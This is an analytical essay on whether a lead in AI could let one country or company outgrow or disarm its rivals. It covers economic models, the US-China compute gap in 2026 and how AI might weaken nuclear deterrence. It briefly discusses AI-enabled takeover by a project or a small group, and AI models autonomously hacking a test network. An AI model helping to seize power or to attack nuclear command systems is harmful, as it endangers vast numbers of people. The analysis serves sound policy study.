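Davidson's main argument is that the biggest economy will pull away from the others once AI can do both desk work and manual work. National economies have been doubling roughly every 30 years, which keeps their relative sizes about the same. With such AI, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who then produce more output, so growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

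He illustrates the argument with the curve Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and t is time. The economy's growth rate is k times its current size. Suppose country A starts at 1, country B starts at one half, and k is 0.05. A starts out growing 5 per cent a year and B 2.5 per cent. A is twice as big as B at the start, three times as big after 10 years, five times after 15 and 21 times after 19. B stays exactly 20 years behind A throughout, so this is the lead-time formula with accelerating growth. A's curve reaches infinity in year 20, which no real economy can do, but the gap becomes large before then.

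To produce 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output, the leader has to be about 6.6 doublings ahead. With a one-year lead, that would require output to double every eight weeks. Davidson thinks workers and factories could eventually double that fast.

Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely tend to grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He finds it plausible that the country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent. Since a 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold, the increase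 has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. Raising that ratio from one third to eight thirds would give a share of 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, which builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if economies were doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

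Davidson takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own AI on the answers of a model that the leader sells. The leader's companies would also have good reasons to spread the technology, because AI would be most valuable where there are workers and factories, and most of these are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The robots and the factories that make the next generation would then be in Germany.

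To prevent this, the American government would have to block many sales that make the country richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which a small group that had seized power might make by using obedient AI to run the economy. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. They might worry about the precedent, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own people from splitting off.

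His second argument is about unclaimed resources, especially in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have a far larger economy than any today. If countries took shares in proportion to their output, one with 60 per cent of output would get 60 per cent of the energy. This would not increase its lead, but it would make a temporary lead permanent, because the others could no longer catch up when technology reached its limits. This matters for the very long run, but not much for defence planning in the 2030s.

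Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop others from copying it. Such an effort would be difficult to hide, so rivals would have some warning.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month. If its capital doubled every year, it would need more than eight years. Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company would overtake the rest of the world.

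### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

An earlier argument by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo depends on technology rather than size. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project could get far enough ahead to take over. He started from Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought that such gradual progress, spread over many companies and countries, would prevent anyone from gaining that much of a lead.

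He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

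Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead because spying and leaks would not speed up nearly as much as research. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than in one laboratory. Investors already fund AI companies for years without a profit, so a project could keep its discoveries to itself.

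The historical claim is the easiest part to doubt. A German army sent back to 1910 would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that nobody then made in sufficient quantity. In Afghanistan, the United States fought an enemy armed largely with weapons from the 1980s and still failed to achieve its goals.

Kokotajlo later admitted a bigger problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which is that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The lead is three years. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower can find those 300 ideas in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

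How long a project's lead lasts depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time doesn't change. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

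This is also the main weakness of the lead-time formula, which treats the lag as fixed. The formula suits a country that does most of its own research and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible. He thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have one.

### How fast a follower can copy

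Kokotajlo also disagrees with Davidson about copying. He argues that if one country's AI is making progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers will still need months to take apart its latest product and work out how to build it, and by then the product will be obsolete. Spies will also have fewer people to recruit once AI has replaced human researchers.

Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without comparable AI. He thinks even AI six months behind would be much slower during such a burst of progress.

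If unaided engineers need six months to copy a product, a leader moving at 100 times the normal pace makes 50 years of progress in that time. If the followers' AI makes copying ten times faster, they finish in about 18 days, during which the leader makes five years of progress. Even a five-year gap would be large in a war, but it would last only as long as the leader's burst of rapid progress.

Davidson accepts that Germany might be unable to keep up during the burst. But he expects the followers' AI to become nearly as good once software progress slows, and if building robots and factories takes many more years, the followers could catch up in that time. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful industry by then. That would probably require physical capital to double in less than three months soon after the burst, and Davidson is unsure that it could. His doubt seems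 reasonable, since he and Hadshar estimate that doubling would take about a year in the early stage.

### A model of two competing blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, builds a model in which a lead can either shrink or grow. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can replace any worker. Income per person depends on how much capital each bloc has, how good its technology is, and how much it multiplies its workforce by deploying AI:

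income ratio = (capital ratio)^α × (technology ratio × deployment ratio)^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of output. If α is one third and both blocs have equal capital, a leader with twice as productive technology and twice the multiplication from AI earns about 2.5 times as much per person as the other bloc.

Three feedbacks can then widen the gap. Better AI can speed up AI research, wide use can produce data that improve the AI, and higher income can pay for more computing hardware. The follower catches up only if copying narrows the gap faster than these feedbacks widen it.

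Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and gives the main results in an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. In 40 to 60 per cent of the runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how fast investment responded, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income and the gap was still growing. In 96 per cent of these cases, AI was speeding up its own development. Those runs took a median of about ten years to reach the 100-fold gap, so the leader's income relative to the follower's typically doubled every 18 months. Only 82 runs reached the same gap through investment and use alone, in a median of 14.5 years.

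These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Stronger copying would lower them. The results on timing are more useful, and show that weak action taken early worked better than strong action taken late. When the follower waited until the leader had five times its income before trying to slow the leader's research and hardware, it avoided over 90 per cent of the cases driven by investment but only 12 per cent of those driven by AI research.

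The model leaves out military power, alliances and third countries, so it has no counterpart to Davidson's German manufacturers. North Korea's example suggests that even a hundredfold gap in income would not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage over a follower with nuclear weapons.

### The American lead at the end of 2026

The best Chinese models seem to be three to nine months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match earlier scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

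Test scores can make the race look closer. MeriTalk reports from Stanford's AI Index that the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, and *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the same findings. But we can't convert a gap in scores into time without knowing how fast the scores are rising. All these comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have not released.

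The measured size of a lead also depends on the choice of benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Dborin (2026) gives an example in *Prediction*. On one popular index, the gap between open and closed models had been shrinking so steadily that a straight-line projection reached zero on 3 December 2026, but the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka still found a gap of three months.

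Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) provides figures for the lead-time formula, measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. But the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The fixed lag in Dborin's data and the shrinking one in Mozilla's lead to very different forecasts, and neither record is long enough to show which is right.

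The gap in computing is larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably held. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

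According to Epoch AI, the research group that published the comparison, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, this ratio of 14 equals 3.8 doublings, or a lag of about 27 months. Comparing dates gives a similar lag of two years, since the record stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and Horinger passed that level in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 by February 2028, a level that the record passed in February 2025. The lag at this site would then have grown to three years. Other Chinese sites could grow faster, and at least two may already match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

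Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Chips are China's main difficulty. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

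Chinese companies have stayed close in models despite this, partly by using American technology. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays an estimate that China has access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A foreign government could cut off that access in a crisis, so it is less useful to an army than to a company.

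The lead therefore depends partly on American policy. Parekh reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three sources in November 2026, and that the lead at the frontier was growing to nine months, from between three and six. Policy could also shorten the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from tighter rules, has published two scenarios for 2028 in which the American lead depends largely on China's access to chips and copied outputs.

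The value of these months also depends on the share of AI research that AI can do by itself. By Amdahl's law, automating half of the work only doubles the pace, and a tenfold pace requires automating 90 per cent. A six-month lead would be worth one year of ordinary progress at the doubled pace and five years at the tenfold pace.

### Which lag matters

In a conventional war, the lag that matters is the one between forces in the field. A lead in AI models produces an equal lead in the field only if the other steps take both countries equally long. Slow procurement can easily use up a lead of a few months. On Park's timetable, a batch of JASSM missiles takes about 53 months from the start of the budget year to the last delivery. Suppose American AI produces a better missile design 4.4 months before China has one as good, but China needs only 48 months to buy and build the missiles. China would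 then have its missiles about two weeks before the United States.

Computing matters most for research and staff work. If two countries have equally good models, the one with seven times as much computing capacity can run about seven times as many AI engineers or intelligence analysts. This advantage may last longer than a lead in models, because a rival can copy a model's answers but has to build or rent its own data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless calls the American lead fragile. The United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but its electricity grid, permit rules and local politics increasingly limit new construction. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid expansion of its power supply as a way to narrow the gap.

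Factories would decide a long industrial race, and China may be ahead in factories. It installs far more industrial robots than the United States, and Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that China is developing AI at every level from chips to applications. If physical capital doubled every year, a country with a one-year lead in factories would produce twice as much as its rival, whichever of them had the better AI models.

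The lag in models matters most when the military product is software. A program that finds missile launchers in satellite images does not have to be manufactured, so a country that already has the satellites could start using a better version within days. For that kind of task, even a three-month lead might be long enough to exploit.

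## Could AI find and disable a rival's nuclear forces?

A rival that can still destroy the leader's cities limits what the leader can do with an AI lead, however long that lead lasts. According to Goldstein and Salib, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, but if AGI breaks deterrence, the danger is severe whoever wins. A state that could disarm its rivals might demand tribute or annex territory, and rivals who expected this would take desperate precautions, such as letting more officers order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib therefore think whether deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first.

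North Korea is the usual example of a nuclear-armed country resisting much richer rivals. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two allies can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. This is imperfect evidence of what nuclear weapons can do, because North Korea also resisted pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006, when its artillery already threatened Seoul. Still, a country leading in AI would probably have to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons before it could dictate to that rival.

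Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces with better sensors and billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, because nuclear weapons are old technology that needs little computing, and they aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib also warn against imagining a "godlike" AI that can do anything, since that assumes the answer.

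### A surprise attack in peacetime

In peacetime most of a nuclear force sits in places that satellites have already found: missile silos, submarine ports, bomber airfields, and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their missile trucks. The main exceptions are a few submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest kind to carry out. The attacker would have to locate those submarines and hit everything else before the victim could launch.

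Hitting everything else requires little AI. A submarine near the coast can fire missiles on low, fast paths that reach even inland targets in about ten minutes. Pimpale draws on *The End of MAD?*, a 2006 article in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled an American surprise attack on Russia. They counted 799 targets and calculated that the attack would require 2,890 warheads. They expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the warning and respond, by which time most of their weapons would be destroyed.

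Russia's defences were in poor shape in 2006, and the plan depended on months of secrecy. The United States normally had eight or nine missile submarines at sea and would have needed more, so Lieber and Press imagined keeping some at sea longer than scheduled while others left port on time. They also imagined readying the bombers without Russia noticing, which Pimpale doubts. If the plan leaked, Russia would go on alert, move its missile trucks out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea, so the attacker would have to find many more moving targets. Pimpale considers coordinating such an operation the biggest uncertainty.

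### Submarines

Missile submarines haven't always been safe. Until the 1970s, Soviet submarines based in the north-west had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The US Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed, then sent aircraft and its own submarines to find them. When longer-range missiles let the submarines stay closer to home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped undersea cables. David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

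In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) considers the United States very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China, whose newer submarines are quieter. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, which suggests how hard these vessels are to hear even at close range.

AI could help most with submarine detection by improving passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. AI can filter out background noise and combine faint signals from many sensors. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that AI applied to passive sonar was the only combination that would improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual improvement and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

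False alarms are one limit on using AI to find submarines. A sonar program must classify thousands or millions of sound samples an hour as submarine or noise. If it classifies a million an hour and mistakes one in every 10,000 for a submarine, it produces 100 false alarms an hour. Engineers can make the program less sensitive, but then it misses more submarines. Better AI should improve this trade-off, but noise and distortion in the sea limit how much. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become too dense, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

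Another reason is that submarines move. In Stefanick's simple model, the searcher detects any submarine within a fixed range and never has a false alarm. The searcher is certain to find a stationary submarine by time T, the time needed to sweep the whole area once. A moving submarine may move into water that has already been swept, so the chance of finding it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 3T, and reaching 99 per cent takes 4.6T. Finding all of ten submarines with a 95 per cent chance would take 5.3T, and the searcher would also have to keep track of those it found first.

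An attacker that lost contact with a submarine even briefly would need more weapons to be sure of destroying it. Pimpale gives 2.25 miles as the range at which a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern missile submarine. After an hour at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere within 5.75 miles of its last known position, and covering that area would take at least 7 such weapons. After six hours, the radius would be 34.5 miles, and covering the area would take at least 235.

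Sensors that don't depend on sound have their own problems. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a sensor a thousand times as sensitive. Ordinary magnetic detectors work at a few hundred metres. Pimpale cites a Chinese one from 2017 with a range of 6 kilometres, which is enough to confirm a suspected position but far too short for searching an ocean. According to the *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer*, magnetic detectors have to fly low or go underwater.

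Radar satellites can search much larger areas, and submarines sometimes leave waves on the surface. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that a shallow, fast submarine makes waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, and software cannot recover a signal that never reaches the surface. Pimpale is more optimistic, calling wake detection highly promising because progress depends mostly on signal processing. Submarines also leave turbulence and small temperature changes behind them, but Stefanick sees no evidence that remote sensors could reliably use any of these effects to find slow, deep submarines in the open ocean.

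Satellite lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres, perhaps 500 in future, but not through cloud or ice. An attacker could wait for clear weather, but would need it over every patrol area at once. Pimpale also mentions neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no shielding can stop. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so detectors have to be huge, and one in Japan uses 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes quantum effects could make them far smaller, but nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

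Underwater drones could carry short-range sensors closer to the submarines, and better AI would help them navigate alone. But drones have less endurance than submarines, diesel engines are noisy, and on a small drone the sensors sit close to the machinery. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so several drones would have to share readings to locate a submarine, and their messages could reveal them. Stefanick thinks drones are unlikely to follow missile submarines reliably in the next decade or two. Pimpale suggests giving them small nuclear power sources, but expects the other side to notice them and respond.

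Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", waters near home that they can defend with ships, aircraft and seabed sensors. An attack submarine that enters a bastion is also in danger. If the defender's sensors detect intruders at three times the rate that intruders detect missile submarines, the defender will find the intruder first three times out of four. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past friendly sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". Better sensors would help both sides, but Stefanick expects them to help the defender more because they are easier to install and maintain close to home.

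The United States instead relies on distance to protect its missile submarines, which can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, much of it far from China. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network that runs from the seabed to space and is meant to expose American and allied submarines in the western Pacific. An article from City St George's, a London university, goes further and suggests that AI, drone ships and new sensors could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. But *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated underwater sound in the North Atlantic and western Pacific and found that climate change is shortening detection ranges in most areas, which makes submarines harder to find.

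Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years, while even AI-designed submarines would take five to seven. That could leave the defender exposed for several years if it relied on new submarines alone. But it could also change its patrols, lay more sensors, or use decoys that play recordings of submarine noise, all of which should be quicker.

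### Road-mobile launchers

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, and finding them is the kind of task AI already does well. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software. Winter-Levy explains that most unclassified studies assume an attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If AI shrinks that area, the attack needs fewer warheads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia use this problem as a model for combining AI with other military technology.

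Satellite cameras alone can't track a rival's nuclear forces continuously, because darkness and cloud mean they can see land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours that year. Continuous tracking requires radar, which works at night and through cloud.

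Radar satellites used to be far too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office considered a system of 21 satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. At a resolution of one metre, the system could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Imaging it 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

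The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but by Fetter and Sankaran's figures, each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as the 2007 design. Matching the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, at $44 billion to $88 billion, so the price of covering a given area has fallen by half at most, before adjusting for inflation. Fewer might be enough, since a large fleet would also pass over each place more often. If AI made satellites ten times cheaper, the same coverage would cost $4 billion to $9 billion, so a more productive arms industry could directly weaken a nuclear deterrent.

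Pimpale thinks that even without an AI advantage, a country could build a satellite constellation that tracks missile trucks continuously, and reports that the United States plans the first launches of its own in 2028. The physicist Thomas MacDonald is less worried. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), he simulated radar satellites hunting for the trucks and found that an attacker would need at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat them. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he adds that other scholars implicitly assume the crews will operate their trucks badly. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) concluded that neither China nor the United States could be completely confident about the outcome.

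The simplest countermeasure is to drive launchers only when no satellite is overhead, though this stops working once satellites are always overhead. The defender can then cover roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and add cloth to block cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could do this within months. Launchers can also be disguised, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on one that looked just like an ordinary lorry. If 300,000 lorries are on the roads and the attacker's software mistakes only one in a thousand for a launcher, it will report 300 false launchers, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

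Decoys multiply the number of targets. A country with 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys presents 1,000 targets, and hitting each one twice would take 2,000 warheads, more than the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. But decoys that behave like real launchers also need crews and fuel.

Pimpale argues that the attacker could then find new ways to search, such as using lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking from a mesh tunnel. The defender could respond with sealed tunnels or electric trucks, but each step would cost more, and the force might end up in a fixed network of expensive shelters that is easier to target. This is a good argument that mobility will provide less protection for the money. It doesn't show that the attacker would win, because the attacker would still have to destroy every shelter that might hold a missile.

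AI can also help countries hide their nuclear forces. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, who argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. For example, Fetter and Sankaran write that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic, and that deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap.

### Command and control

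An attacker who couldn't find every weapon might try to block the order to use them. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network, and the hardest to assess. Much of the software is old and, in Pimpale's view, almost certainly has flaws. Many of the computers aren't connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet virus reached computers in Iran's nuclear programme that weren't connected either.

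AI became much better at hacking in 2026. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. In December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models, working without human help, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to compromise it. The median cost with the newer model was $168.

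The institute's test was still much easier than an attack on nuclear command. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A real attacker would know far less about the network. It would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete intelligence because, as Winter-Levy notes, a trial on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A failed test costs the institute a little money, but a failed intrusion into nuclear command could put the rival's forces on alert. The malware would also have to work at a chosen minute, against separate networks that run different software and in some cases may have no digital parts.

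These differences are a reason for caution about the result, but the speed of the change is alarming. AI went from beating the small network to beating the hardest one in eight months, so a rival whose models were even a few months behind might be unable to find and fix its flaws before the leader could use them.

Radio links have weaknesses too. Submerged submarines can receive orders only at very low frequencies, and the land transmitters that send them are large, fixed and easy to bomb. The American aircraft that would replace these transmitters have about a ninth of the power, so Pimpale thinks an attacker could jam their signals. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could delay orders to submarines, and to missile trucks if it destroyed the communications satellites. Silos would be harder to cut off because extra buried cables are cheap.

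New technology can also strengthen command and control. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 satellites like SpaceX's Starlinks, two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on Earth, so shooting down a few would achieve little. Such a network would help missile trucks and command posts, but not submarines deep underwater.

Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to strike back if Britain is destroyed. Russia has a system for retaliating after its leaders are lost. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes, which could be long enough to destroy silos but probably not to find submarines. Killing the leaders would also remove the people who could surrender.

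### The odds of destroying every target

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has the same chance, p, of finding and destroying each. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
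| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 |

An attacker can improve these odds by firing several weapons at each target. If each weapon has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, four have a 99.99 per cent chance. Extra weapons don't help, however, if the launcher isn't where they are aimed.

Mistakes about location are also likely to be correlated, because one trick can fool the same software many times. Correlation makes both complete success and widespread failure more likely. If all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 1 per cent chance of destroying nothing.

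In a more realistic case, there might be a 5 per cent chance that the rival has a disguise the attacker doesn't know about, which would save half the launchers. If it doesn't, the attacker has a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that about 50 survive. Better missiles could not raise the chance of complete success above 95 per cent, because they would not help the attacker find disguised launchers.

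A rival could realistically have disguises that the attacker doesn't know about. Fetter and Sankaran point out that countries may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so software trained on peacetime images could work well for years and then fail in a war. The attacker couldn't rehearse a strike on another country's nuclear forces to discover the problem beforehand.

Pimpale responds that the attacker doesn't need to destroy every missile if it has enough interceptors to stop the ones that survive. Pimpale also expects the country with better AI to improve its methods faster than the defender can respond, and estimates that a disarming strike could become possible two to five years after that country gains a sufficient lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the defender has the easier task, because it only has to make the attacker doubt that it has found everything. Netting,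 decoys and faster trucks can do this without advanced AI.

If AI improves gradually, Winter-Levy and Lalwani seem to have the better argument. In separate studies of trucks and submarines, MacDonald and Stefanick both found that the defender had practical countermeasures. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change the result. Winter-Levy also notes that a rival might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. That may be a bigger danger than the satellites Pimpale discusses, which other countries could see being launched.

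### Would destroying 90 per cent be enough?

A strike that destroyed only some of a rival's nuclear weapons might still have some value. *The End of MAD* (Glaser 2025) describes the debate over new technology as a contest between retaliatory forces and damage-limitation forces. But many academics think that damage limitation is pointless against a large arsenal. Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had 600 warheads in 2025. Destroying 90 per cent of them would leave 60, enough to devastate the United States.

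American governments have long taken the other side. As Winter-Levy describes their view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it is worth being able to destroy most of a rival's weapons. If the rival believes the United States can do this, American threats also become more credible.

Destroying 90 per cent of a rival's warheads would probably reduce the damage from retaliation by less than 90 per cent. A country with few warheads left would probably aim them at the largest cities, so the first few would do the most harm. If, as a rough guess, damage grows with the square root of the number of warheads, 60 warheads would do 32 per cent as much damage as 600. Destroying 540 of the 600 would then prevent only 68 per cent of the damage.

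In the earlier auction example, a large state that cared little about the dispute had to remove more than 96 per cent of the expected damage. If the same numbers applied here, even one surviving warhead would leave slightly too much expected damage. For the state that cared ten times as much, the threshold was a little over 60 per cent, so a 90 per cent strike would be enough.

Pimpale adds that a country might choose not to retaliate after losing most of its weapons. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The attacked country would still have most of its cities to lose, so its leaders might prefer to negotiate. But they might also launch on warning, before they knew how limited the attack was.

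A government considering such a strike would also have to consider how reliable the 90 per cent figure was. If failures were independent, a strike that destroyed an average of 90 out of 100 launchers would almost always leave between 4 and 16. But if half the launchers were protected by a disguise the attacker didn't know about, more than 50 could survive.

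## Could cheaper production make missile defence pay?

If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, the attacker would still have to stop the other 30. If its arms industry could make interceptors at a fraction of today's price, the attacker could buy enough to shoot them down. This wouldn't require a new kind of weapon, because American engineers were already testing interceptors against mock missiles around 1960.

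### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a defender has to spend more than a dollar, a rival with the same budget can always add missiles faster than the defender can add interceptors.

The idea comes from Cold War arguments over missile defence. As Pimpale recounts, the United States designed its Nike Zeus system in the late 1950s to stop a few dozen missiles, but by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. The next design, Nike-X, had much better radars and computers, but each battery of its short-range missiles protected such a small area that a large city might have needed several. Some officials also feared that the Soviets would respond by building more missiles. In 1967 the government cut the plan to a "thin" defence against China's small arsenal. The last version, which protected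 only missile silos, operated briefly before shutting down in 1976.

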